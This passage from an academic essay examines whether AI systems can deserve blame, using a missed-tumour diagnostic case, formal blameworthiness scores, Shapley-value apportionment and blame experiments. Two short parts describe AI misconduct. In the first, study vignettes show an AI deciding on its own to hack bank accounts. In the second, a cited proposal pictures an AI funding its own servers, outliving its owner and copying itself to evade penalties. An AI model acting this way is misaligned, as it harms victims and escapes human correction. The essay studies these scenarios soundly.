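Beckers describes responsibility as "a weaker notion that necessarily precedes judgments of blame and praise". An agent must be responsible for an outcome to be to blame for it, but responsibility alone is not enough, so a machine that met his definition of responsibility would not necessarily be to blame. In his view, a definition of blame would also have to consider whether the outcome was bad, whether it was worse than the outcome of the alternative, and what the action cost the agent.

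In the tumour case, suppose the system estimates the chance of an untreated tumour at 0.03 if it reports "clear" and 0 if it reports "refer". Reporting "clear" caused the harm, and "refer" was safer, so the system is responsible. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is the rise in the probability of the outcome plus α times the rise in the probability of causing it. Here both rises are 0.03, so the degree is 0.03 + 0.03α. The definition leaves open the value of α, the weight given to the second rise.

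Referring a patient always reduces the risk to 0, so the system is responsible for every tumour it misses, provided it gave the miss a probability above 0. It could avoid this only by referring every patient. If Beckers's "responsible" meant "blameworthy", this would be absurd, because no pathologist works to that standard. As a weaker notion it is tolerable, because it picks out the reports we might want to examine further.

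### Whether the system meant it

People usually resent a harm more if somebody intended it, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also have a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intended to affect an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis would not plant the bomb if it could not affect whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it could not affect Sibella. By this test, he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

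To apply the test, we fix the outcome at whatever value it would have after the agent's chosen action, and ask whether some alternative action would then be at least as good for the agent. If so, the agent acted in order to affect that outcome. If an agent has several aims, we may have to fix several outcomes at once, and we look for the smallest set that passes the test. Of the values the agent thought possible, it intended the one with the highest expected utility. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung and loses the patient therefore operated in order to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death, because survival had the higher expected utility for him.

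To be a candidate for this test, a machine needs probabilities for what might happen and utilities for the results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also assume that it maximises expected utility. Suppose a referral lowers the system's utility by 1 and an untreated tumour lowers it by 20. The expected utility of "clear" is then −0.03 × 20 = −0.6, and that of "refer" is −1. The system reports "clear", and since this was its best option, the report counts as an intended action.

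The untreated tumour does not count as an intended outcome. If we fix the tumour's fate at what it would be after "clear", then "refer" is worth −0.6 − 1 = −1.6, which is still worse than the −0.6 for "clear". If we fix the referral cost at 0, as it would be after "clear", then "refer" is worth 0 and becomes the better option. So the system reported "clear" to avoid the referral cost, and the untreated tumour was a side effect. The result would be different for a system with a positive utility for untreated tumours.

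It is less clear that these utilities belong to the system. Many classifiers have none written down. They produce a number, and somebody sets the threshold above which they report "refer". We can infer utilities from that threshold, since an agent that chooses "clear" at a risk of 0.03 to avoid a loss of 1 must assign a missed tumour a loss of no more than 1/0.03, or about 33. But if the developer set the threshold, the utilities we infer reflect how *she* weighed missed tumours against referrals, and an intention derived from them gives us a reason to question her.

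The verdict also depends on the model, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. In one version of the trolley problem, a man on a side track stops the trolley when it hits him. An agent who diverts the trolley intends only the hit if the model has separate variables for the hit and his death, but also intends his death if a single variable covers both.

### What a score of 0.027 tells us

With the same estimates, δ is 0.03. For a referral cost of 1 and N = 10, the cost factor is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9, so the system's degree of blameworthiness is 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027.

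Suppose the clinic uses a printed card instead. The clinician compares the largest dark patch on the slide with a circle, records "clear" if the patch is smaller, and otherwise refers the patient. A note on the back gives the chance of a missed tumour after "clear" as 3 in 100. With the same numbers, the card's "clear" also scores 0.027. Nobody thinks the card deserves blame, so the score cannot be what makes the system deserve it.

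If the system's weights were fixed before the patient arrived, its report on each possible image was settled in advance, just as somebody decided in advance what the card would recommend for each slide. So that can't be the reason for saying that the card, unlike the system, doesn't choose anything. The system's rule is far more complicated than the card's, and nobody wrote it. Perhaps a rule can be so complicated, or complicated in such a way, that following it amounts to making a judgement for which one can be blamed, but we couldn't use the score to determine when that happens.

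The score measures the quality of a decision, which is useful to know about a card, a classifier or a pathologist. We can use the score to judge what a decision-maker deserves only if we already know that the decision-maker could deserve blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rely on such knowledge when they ignore the problem of free will and assume that agents always have choices.

Another difficulty arises if the system's estimate was poor. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge a lazy doctor by the probabilities he should have had. If a well-trained system would have put the risk at 0.20, we could use that number and get a score of 0.18. But "should have had" means something different here, because the doctor was at fault for not reading the warnings and the system had no warnings to read. Better training would have improved its estimate, and the training was the developer's job.

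### Reasons to think a machine cannot be culpable

Since the scores do not settle premise 4, we need an account of what it takes to deserve blame. Sparrow's requirement that we be able to punish the machine, and so make it suffer, seems too simple. A murderer who dies in his sleep the next day deserved blame, although nobody will punish him.

But a stronger version of the thought is that blaming someone involves making a demand, to which the person can respond by feeling guilty, apologising, or arguing that the blame is unfair. The murderer was capable of these responses, whether or not he lived to make them, but the diagnostic system never was. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, report related objections from other writers, who say that machines lack the moral understanding that blame requires and the sentience to comprehend what it means to harm someone.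 On this version, punishment matters mainly as evidence, because a system that couldn't experience anything we did to it as punishment probably can't experience blame as blame either.

This objection would not apply to a machine that could suffer and feel guilt. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) makes an argument that does not depend on consciousness. It argues that to be governed by norms, a system must treat some actions as forbidden, not merely penalized, and must be able to stop before taking one, even if carrying on has the highest expected value. In the paper's example, an autopilot that gets contradictory readings in a storm goes on computing the best course from them, whereas a human pilot stops relying on them because it is impermissible to continue on that basis.

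Sarma claims that systems trained by optimisation cannot meet either requirement, and mainly targets language models trained on human feedback. People rank the model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict the rankings and gives each output a single number. That number has to combine accuracy, politeness and safety, because the training method can improve only one quantity at a time. Enough of one value can then make up for a loss in any other, so Sarma argues that nothing is really forbidden and that such a system remains an instrument, however sophisticated it becomes.

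Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and their degree of blameworthiness weighs the risk of harm against cost. If Sarma is right that no norm can govern a machine that fits this model perfectly, then the more closely a machine fits it, the less reason we have to blame the machine.

Sarma presents the argument as a proof, but it depends on a doubtful inference from how a system was trained to what the trained system does. Training adjusts a network's weights to increase a number, but the trained network computes its output from those weights and the input, and it need not be maximising anything. Natural selection also favoured a single quantity, reproductive success, and it produced people who regard some acts as out of the question. The requirement of absolute boundaries may also be too strict. Someone who thinks that any duty gives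 way when enough lives are at stake is still to blame if she lies for money. The argument is convincing about the diagnostic system, which compares a number with a threshold and has no forbidden reports, but it does not show that optimisation could never produce a machine that deserves blame.

### Reasons to think a machine could be

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. He and Philip Pettit had earlier set out three conditions that make a group fit to be held responsible. The group must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge its options in moral terms, and have the control needed to choose between them. Feelings are not among these conditions. Many people believe that an oil company can deserve blame for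 a spill without believing that the company feels anything, and it would be arbitrary to demand more of a machine than of a company.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that companies are made of people. When a company apologises, somebody in it can be ashamed, and when it weighs up the risk of a spill, somebody understands what a spill would do. The moral judgement may belong to the company's procedures, as List and Pettit think, or it may come from the company's members, and a machine has no members to supply it.

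The diagnostic system does not meet List and Pettit's conditions. Its choice matters morally, and it may have control in Beckers's thin sense, but it turns images into numbers and has no view about whether missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. A language model that can explain why a missed cancer matters is a more serious candidate, although Sarma would say it only produces the words. If a machine did meet the conditions, we would have grounds for blaming it that were independent of both Beckers's definition and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. A formal verdict that it was to blame could then be true, and would close the gap.

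Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require much less. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The argument for this functional account is that we never inspect people's minds before reacting to what they do, so if behaviour is good enough evidence for people, it should be good enough for machines. The diagnostic system might not qualify if its weights no longer change, but a version that kept learning in the clinic probably would.

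Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from blame, so their account does not bring us closer to a culpable machine. They think that an artificial agent can be the source of an evil, and that we may respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, but not that it therefore deserves blame. Treating a formal score for such an agent as a measure of its culpability would relabel the responsibility gap without closing it, and Floridi and Sanders would presumably agree.

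The most radical proposal is to hold machines responsible without asking what they deserve. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons. Leibo and colleagues think we can give a machine only the useful parts of the bundle, including "culpability and contracting without consciousness attribution". Their main example is an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then does harm, there may be no human to answer for it. Maritime law has long had a similar problem with ships whose owners are far away or hidden behind other companies, and it allows courts to arrest and sell the ship.

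Leibo and colleagues also answer Sparrow by listing four purposes of penalties that do not require a machine to suffer. A penalty can deter other agents, satisfy people's need for justice, take a faulty system out of use, or correct its behaviour. A program might evade a penalty by copying itself and carrying on under a new name, so Leibo and colleagues discuss registers and identities that a program could not discard. But withdrawing the diagnostic system from clinics, or retraining it, would serve some of these purposes.

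This is relabelling by the test proposed earlier, since the community's decision is the only ground for calling the machine culpable. Leibo and colleagues would probably reject the test. As pragmatists, they ask whether a distinction makes a practical difference, and they would see none if a machine that society *treats* as culpable gets the same penalties and corrections as one that really is. Their argument is strongest for machines without owners, where nobody else can be held responsible. But the tumour case involves a developer and a clinic, so the distinction does matter in practice. If the family accepted that the system was to blame, they might stop asking what the developer knew. Lima and colleagues describe a worry that AI systems could shield people in this way, by absorbing blame that those people deserve.

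### Experiments on blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on whether machines take blame off people. The participants were from the UK and the US, with 50 in the first experiment and about 160 in each of the others. They read about an AI system and a user, Henry Brown, whose interaction led to the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the AI and Brown were each a cause of the losses and how much each was to blame.

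The second and third experiments varied who decided what. In the third, Henry and the AI swapped roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. The table shows the average blame ratings. The effect size is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

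| What happened | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| Henry asks the AI for money and it decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI decides both to get money and to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |
| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank | 86.5 | 57.2 | 0.73 |
| The AI tells Henry to make money and he decides to hack | 93.8 | 25.3 | 1.80 |

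Participants were willing to blame the machine. The first experiment, which used the situation in the second row without Henry's political ambitions, gave much the same result, with average ratings of 78 for the AI and 45 for Henry. But participants blamed the machine less than a man who did the same thing. The AI's average rating was about 74 when it chose to hack the bank after a vague request, compared with about 94 for Henry when he made the same choice (effect size 0.94).

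Henry's rating falls from 87 to 50 between the first two rows, but the machine's greater autonomy may not be the reason, because Henry's intent also changes. In the first row he is a malicious user who orders a crime, and in the second he makes an innocent request. His rating might have fallen just as far if he had made that request to a human assistant. None of the five experiments included a version without an AI, so we can't determine from them how much blame its presence removed.

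The last two experiments come closer. In the fourth, which added the system's developer, participants blamed Henry less, significantly so when the AI had chosen the hacking itself. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, so the developer, another human, drew the blame away from Henry. In the fifth, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. When Henry had made only the vague request, his average blame was 28, compared with 50 in the second experiment. This suggests that people blame a user less when they are told about more components, although the two experiments recruited their participants separately. Carro and Lagnado also cite a study by Joo, who found that people who see more of a mind in an AI system blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

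Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results "run counter to the so-called responsibility gap", because participants still held humans causally responsible even when the AI had acted autonomously. But a responsibility gap can arise only if everybody took proper care, and the developers in their stories were at fault. In one version, testing had revealed that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants gave this developer an average of 78 for blame, against 49 for the AI and 88 for Henry, who had ordered the hacking. In the other version, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the problem.

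Earlier work suggests that people's answers depend heavily on whether they already accept something like premise 4. Lima and colleagues ran three studies about harmful decisions by AI systems, with 1,153 participants in total. When a decision seemed unfair or more harmful, participants blamed the designers and users more, but blamed the machine little or no more. For example, when the explanation for a decision cited a person's race or gender, blame rose for the people behind the system but not for the system itself. Simple explanations did not affect how much participants blamed the people or the system unless they revealed this kind of discrimination.

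Participants who thought that blaming a machine was a suitable response blamed it as much as they blamed the people, while those who didn't chose not to blame it. This result is a correlation, which Lima and colleagues found in participants' written explanations after they had tried and failed to change how autonomous the systems seemed.

These studies measure how people assign blame, which does not establish who deserves it. Premise 4 could still be true even if every participant had given the AI 100 out of 100 for blame, just as a crowd can unanimously blame an innocent man. Even on the practice-first view, ratings are not enough, because the blame must also be fitting. The ratings are more relevant to Danaher's worry about scapegoats, and to companies that might gain from describing their products as colleagues with minds of their own.

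### A machine that scores itself

The formulas can also guide a machine's choices, even if the machine cannot deserve blame. Beckers suggests that designers could build a system to avoid becoming responsible for harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly expect autonomous agents to use mainly the forward-looking parts of their account, especially the degree of blameworthiness, because an agent can compute it before acting. Such a system would calculate a score for each option and use the scores to choose.

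Suppose the designers program the diagnostic system to report "refer" whenever "clear" would score above 0.02. For the patient with an estimated risk of 0.03, "clear" scores 0.027, so the system would have referred him and he would have received treatment. For a patient with a risk of 0.01, "clear" scores 0.009, so the system would report "clear". In a case this simple, a threshold on the risk itself would work just as well, since with these costs a score of 0.02 corresponds to a risk of about 0.022. The score could be more useful where a system has many options with different costs.

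Designers would have to be careful about which harms they include. An unnecessary referral is also a harm. Assuming that a tumour always goes untreated after "clear", the patient with a 0.03 risk has a 0.97 chance of being healthy, so reporting "refer" raises the probability of an unnecessary referral from 0 to 0.97. "Refer" scores the full 0.97 for this harm, with no reduction for cost, because "clear" costs less. "Clear" scores only 0.027 for the untreated tumour. A system that simply chose the lower score would report "clear" and leave any tumour untreated.

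Changing N would not correct this, because N matters only where there is a reduction for cost. The designers would have to weight each harm, and the system would refer this patient only if they counted an untreated tumour as more than about 36 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

They would also have to decide whether the system should avoid harm or only avoid causing it. A system designed only to avoid causing harm would turn on the second switch of Beckers's bomb, which is a good reason to prefer his order of priorities. These are moral decisions, and people can be culpable for making them carelessly, whether or not we also blame the machine.

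## Dividing blame among people and machines

The degree of blameworthiness is calculated for one agent at a time, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. This works for a developer deciding whether to release a system, but gives odd results when several people contribute to a harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the problem in the tragedy of the commons, where a group of fishermen all overfish and the stock collapses. If each of them justifiably expected the others to overfish, each gets a very low score. Yet the group could have saved the stock by acting together, so its degree of blameworthiness is close to 1.

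### A hundred fishermen

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) make the example more specific in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and if at least 10 of them overfish this year, the fish will die out. Each thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will overfish, so all 100 do.

One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly 9 of the other 99 overfish. Suppose he gives each of them an independent 20 per cent chance of overfishing. The probability that exactly 9 do is about 0.0017, and if we ignore costs, this is his degree of blameworthiness. If all the fishermen think alike, their 100 scores add up to only 0.17. If each gives the others a 50 per cent chance of overfishing, his score falls below one in a hundred million billion. So the more strongly the fishermen expect each other to overfish, the less blameworthy each of them is. We can't correct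 this by substituting more reasonable beliefs, as we did for the drunk driver, because the fishermen's prediction came true.

This resembles a responsibility gap, since the group seems clearly to blame and its members' scores account for only a small part of that blame. But no machine is involved, and every party is a person who can deserve blame. The fishermen also foresaw the harm, but each lacked control because nobody could have saved the fish alone. The developer in the tumour case, by contrast, could have prevented the harm by herself but did not foresee it.

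The fishermen's low scores probably don't excuse them. "The fish would have died anyway" is a poor excuse from someone who overfished to buy a bigger boat, though a better one from someone whose children were hungry. Beckers's definition would hold both responsible, because each helped cause the collapse and could have made it at least slightly less likely. The scores may therefore be low because the measure is faulty, not because nobody is to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest scoring the fishermen as if they were a single agent, but leave open how to divide that score among the individual fishermen.

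### Scoring the group and dividing the score

Friedenberg and Halpern first define a degree of blameworthiness for groups. For an individual, the formula compares two actions. For a group, it compares two epistemic states: E₁, the probabilities as they were, and E₂, the probabilities that the group could have brought about by coordinating. The fishermen might have installed sensors to monitor each other's catches, for example, or lobbied for a legal limit. For a group G:

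degree of blameworthiness of G relative to E₂ = δ × (N − max(c(G, E₂) − c(G, E₁), 0)) / N

Here δ is how much less likely the outcome is under E₂ than under E₁, and c includes the cost of getting organised. As before, we take the highest value over the available alternatives. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is so hard that the group's degree is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, the degree is high, even if they wouldn't have wanted to agree.

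The second step is to divide the whole group's degree among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the members' shares add up to the whole group's degree.
- *Symmetry*: renaming the members makes no difference to their shares.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if a member adds at least as much to the degree of every group in one scenario as in another, her share in the first scenario is at least as large.

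A theorem that Young proved in 1985 implies that only one rule satisfies all three. This is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. To calculate it, imagine the members joining the group one at a time, and note how much each raises the group's degree on joining. A member's share is her average contribution over all possible orders of joining. In symbols, with n members in total:

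share of j = Σ [(|G| − 1)! × (n − |G|)! / n!] × (degree of G − degree of G without j)

The sum runs over every group G that includes j, and the fraction in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which j's arrival completes G.

Suppose the fishermen could have made an agreement at no cost, and that anyone outside it would have overfished. Saving the fish would have required 91 of them to hold back, so a group of 90 has degree 0 and a group of 91 has degree 1. A fisherman makes a difference only if he is the 91st to join. Each of the 100 fishermen is 91st in 1/100 of the possible joining orders, so each has a share of 1/100, and the shares add up to 1.

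Members who behaved well can also get a share of the blame. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, all seven members of a committee want a bill to pass, which takes four votes, but five of them vote no. One of the five had thought that each of the others was 60 per cent likely to vote yes, and that members could raise these chances by pressuring each other. Relative to her beliefs, the committee's degree of blame is about 0.390 and her share is 0.073. If changing her vote would have cost her less, her share would be 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still gets 0.022, because she could have pressured her colleagues.

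Each of these numbers depends on one member's beliefs and costs, so different members' numbers need not add up to the committee's total. Efficiency guarantees that they do only if we judge everyone by the same epistemic state. A group has no obvious beliefs of its own, so somebody has to choose one, for instance by asking what society would consider reasonable to believe.

### Thirds and halves

We can apply the same method to the missed tumour, with the developer, the diagnostic system and the clinician as the three players. If we judge the case in hindsight and ignore costs, every group with at least one member has degree 1, because any one of the three could have prevented the harm. Whoever joins first raises the degree from 0 to 1, and the other two add nothing. Each player comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/3.

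If we remove the system from the list because it cannot deserve blame, two orders remain. The developer comes first in one and the clinician in the other, so each gets 1/2. The developer's share has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, although her conduct, knowledge and options haven't changed. If we had instead listed the system as two components, either of which could have prevented the wrong report, each human's share would have fallen to 1/4. Carro and Lagnado's participants also seemed to blame a user less when they read about more components.

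The result can be stranger in the remote clinic, where a clinician without the machine would have sent the patient home. Withholding the system would not have helped, so the developer adds nothing to any group and gets 0, even though her release of the system was an actual cause of the harm. The system and the clinician get 1/2 each. If we exclude the system from the division, the clinician bears all the blame for accepting a report she couldn't check.

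No blame is left over in any of these divisions because the Efficiency axiom rules it out. Anyone who doubts that the blame for a harm always belongs to particular people will doubt this axiom. Friedenberg and Halpern think the philosopher David Cooper would reject it for some collective wrongs, which he compared to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. The harm done by Da Silva's loosely organised garage developers may be one of these wrongs.

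Moreover, the group's degree of blame is 1 only because we used hindsight. Before the release, the developer put the probability of an untreated tumour at 0.010. Relative to that estimate, the group's degree of blame is at most 0.010, even if the three parties could have removed the risk at no cost. So when nobody could have foreseen the harm, the situation that worried Matthias, there is almost no blame for the Shapley value to divide.

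Suppose we use hindsight anyway and keep the system on the list. This system cannot deserve its third of the blame, for the reasons in the previous section, so we have to decide what to do with that third. We could give it to the developer because she built the system, which would leave her with 2/3 and the clinician with 1/3. We could split it between them, which gives the same result as removing the system from the list. Following Porter, we might also give some of it to a regulator who approved the system. If we left it unassigned, nobody would bear that third of the blame, and the responsibility gap would return.

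The Shapley value gives us no reason to prefer any of these options. Transferring the system's third of the blame to a developer who was not careless would leave the responsibility gap open under a different name.

In a footnote to *Responsibility of AI Systems*, Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) make the more hopeful claim that measuring artificial agents' degrees of responsibility is "key to bridging responsibility gaps". A degree of one third may fairly summarise the system's causal role, but the gap was never a lack of causal responsibility. Their more modest suggestion is easier to accept. They would leave courts to assign responsibility, and they expect courts to need automated tools to analyse complicated accidents.

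### Harm that nobody could have prevented

Sometimes part of a risk remains whatever anyone does, and it would be unfair to divide that part among those involved. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value in a way that allows for this. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. If neither brakes, they will certainly crash. If both brake, the first car has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance, so they still crash with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

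Suppose neither brakes. To score a group, Mu and Najib keep its members' actual behaviour fixed, assume that the others do their best to avoid a crash, and calculate the probability that they crash anyway:

| Cars whose behaviour we keep fixed | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| The first | 0.6 |
| The second | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car adds 0.48 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.64. The second car adds 0.08 or 0.4, so its share is 0.24. The first car gets a larger share because its brakes work better, so its failure to use them made more difference. The shares add up to 0.88, leaving 0.12 unassigned.

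Unlike the divisions in the missed-tumour case, this one leaves a part unassigned, and that part has a clear meaning. But the shares also depend on each car's capabilities. If the second car had brakes as good as the first's, each would get 0.48, so the second car's share would double for the same behaviour. That makes sense if we want to measure missed opportunities to prevent a crash. But it is a drawback for a manufacturer considering better brakes, because the car would get a larger share whenever it failed to use them.

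Mu and Najib divide causal responsibility after the event, and say they do not aim to formalise moral responsibility. They also show how to compute stable strategies for agents that weigh their rewards, such as a shorter journey, against the responsibility they would incur.

### Properties that conflict

The Shapley value is one of several ways to divide blame. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared five methods for teams that make a series of decisions together. The total to explain is the team's *inefficiency*, meaning how much better its expected result would have been if everyone had acted optimally. The five methods are:

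- *Marginal contribution*: blame each agent for the improvement it could have made alone.
- *Max-efficient rationality*: assign as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could have improved.
- *Shapley value*: average each agent's contribution over all orders of joining.
- *Banzhaf index*: average each agent's contribution over all groups it could join, giving every group equal weight.
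- *Average participation*: for each group, divide the improvement it could have made equally among the members who make a difference to at least one group, then average over all groups.

The table applies them to the original tumour case and to the clinic with two diagnostic systems, where a "clear" from either system was enough to block the scan. In the second column of results, the two systems are the only players.

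| Method | Original tumour case | Two diagnostic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 each, 3 in total | 0 each |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 in total, divided in any way | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
| Banzhaf index | 1/4 each, 3/4 in total | 1/2 each |
| Average participation | 1/3 each | 1/6 each, 1/3 in total |

Only the Shapley value gives definite shares that add up to exactly 1 in both cases. Marginal contribution assigns a total of three times the harm in the first case and none of it in the second, because either system would have blocked the scan without the other.

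Triantafyllou and colleagues prove, however, that a complete division has a price. No method can satisfy all four of these properties:

1. *Efficiency*: the blame adds up to the team's inefficiency.
2. *Symmetry*: agents who contribute equally to the inefficiency get equal blame.
3. *Invariance*: an agent who makes no difference to any group gets no blame.
4. *Performance monotonicity*: if the others' behaviour stays the same, an agent never gets more blame for acting in a way that produces an equal or better result.

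The Shapley value has the first three, so it must lack the fourth. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a clinic's results have the following values, where scanning everyone is safe but expensive:

| | Clinician follows the reports | Clinician scans everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests carefully | 10 | 5 |
| Developer is careless | 0 | 2 |

The developer is in fact careless. If the clinician follows the reports, the result is 0. She could have raised it to 2 alone, but she could have added nothing if a careful developer had already raised it to 10, so her Shapley share of the blame is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. If she scans everyone, the result is 2, and she could not have raised it alone. But a careful developer would have raised it only to 5, and she could then have added another 5 by following the reports, so her share is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The Shapley value therefore assigns her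 more blame for scanning everyone than for following the reports, even though scanning everyone protects patients from the developer's carelessness.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. Two agents jointly steered a vehicle across a grid with dangerous squares, and the second could override the first but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent chose its policy using a model of how the first behaved, so it did best when that model was correct. It also received the least blame when the model was correct under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

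Uncertainty about what the agents did creates another conflict, between assigning all the blame and being sure that no one is overblamed. When the researchers applied the Shapley value to an estimate of the agents' behaviour, it typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They propose giving each agent the lowest share consistent with the evidence, following the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Missing evidence then doesn't cause anyone to be overblamed, but the shares no longer add up to all the blame.

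### How much the clinician contributes

The clinician's third of the blame is hard to square with how little she may have contributed. If she always accepts the system's report, anyone who has seen the report already knows what she will do. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use this idea to measure a person's causal responsibility when she works with an automated system. For a system that sorts cases into two categories, the measure is:

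human responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the system's output. H(X), the *entropy* of X, is our uncertainty about her action before we see the output, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The measure is 0 if the output determines her action and 1 if she acts independently of it. Suppose the system reports "refer" half the time and the clinician departs from one in ten reports of each kind. Her share is then about 0.47, so even occasional disagreement raises it substantially.

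The measure describes the clinician's behaviour over many cases, not her part in one patient's harm. It also doesn't distinguish good judgement from bad, so a clinician who ignored the system and tossed a coin would score 1. Douer and Meyer present the model as a first step. It assumes that the human's and the system's characteristics are fully known and don't change, and it ignores timing.

They tested the model in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Sixty students played quality inspectors, who had to decide from the length of a rectangle whether a product was faulty. Faulty products tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the product. For half the students the overlap was large, which made them weak inspectors, and for the other half it was smaller. Everyone worked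 with two systems, one of which classified 69 per cent of products correctly and the other 87 per cent. Douer and Meyer calculated the share of responsibility that a perfectly rational inspector would have, and compared it with what the students did:

| Inspector | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
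| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when weak inspectors worked with the strong system. These students relied too much on their own judgement and would have done better by always following the system, so the larger human share made the results worse. A hospital that told its clinicians to rely more on their own judgement, to keep people responsible, might also get worse results if the clinicians were less accurate than the system.

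Douer and Meyer cite Matthias but describe the responsibility gap as a difficulty in dividing *causal* responsibility between humans and intelligent systems, which is not the kind of responsibility he found missing. The measure could still provide evidence about culpability. A clinician who cannot judge slides should have a share near 0, which supports her claim that she could not have caught the error. A trained pathologist working with the same system should have a much higher share. If his measured share were also near 0, he would probably have been approving reports without looking at the slides, and we could blame him for that.

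Douer and Meyer conclude that a human in the loop does not necessarily contribute meaningfully to the outcome. Giving her an equal share of the blame would not ensure that she does.

### Sharing the bill

Apportionment is easier to defend as a way of sharing costs than as a measure of what people deserve. Someone has to pay for the patient's treatment and compensate the family, so it is sensible to require efficiency, which means that the shares add up to the whole bill. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that accountants and economists already use the Shapley value to divide the cost of shared resources. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied it to legal cases in which the damage one person does depends on what others did earlier, and found that the results seemed to fit some existing case law.

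The shares may be most useful after the victim has been paid. Under joint and several liability, a party that has paid the family in full can try to recover some of that money from the others who are liable. Suppose the family is awarded $300,000 and the clinic pays it all. If the three players' shares are equal, each is $100,000, but the diagnostic system has no money. A court could add the system's share to the developer's and order her company to pay the clinic $200,000. The court could justify this on the grounds that the company is best placed to improve the system or insure against its errors, without claiming that the developer deserves twice as much blame as the clinician.

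This defence works better for sharing costs than for setting incentives. A clinic that had to pay its Shapley share could pay more for scanning everyone than for trusting a careless developer's system, as in the example above. Marginal contribution avoids this problem, but in the original tumour case each of the three parties would have to pay the full cost of the harm. Under average participation, the shares never add up to more than the total cost, but they may not cover all of it, and the measure satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity.

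The list of parties also affects incentives. If each component of a product counted as a separate party, with its own insurance, a company could reduce its share by dividing its product into more components. A regulator who adopted such a rule would therefore have to decide which parties to count before calculating shares, and would probably want to count a company and everything it sells as one party.

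## Decision procedures that always leave someone responsible

One can try to design a decision procedure in advance so that someone will be responsible for any harm that results, instead of dividing blame afterward. Logicians have worked out which procedures have this property and how hard it is to check for it.

### Responsibility voids

Most of this work uses the same definition, under which a party is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the party had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, base this definition on the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. They take the principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in order to argue against it. The principle also gives only a necessary condition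 for responsibility, whereas the definition treats the ability to prevent an outcome as sufficient once the outcome has occurred.

An outcome of a shared decision is a *responsibility void* if no single party meets the chosen definition of responsibility for it. Braham and van Hees wrote about such outcomes in *Responsibility Voids* (2011). Logicians often call them "responsibility gaps", and Jiang and Naumov treat the two terms as synonyms. But it helps to distinguish the terms, because whether a void exists depends on a formal definition, while whether a gap exists in Matthias's sense depends on who deserves blame.

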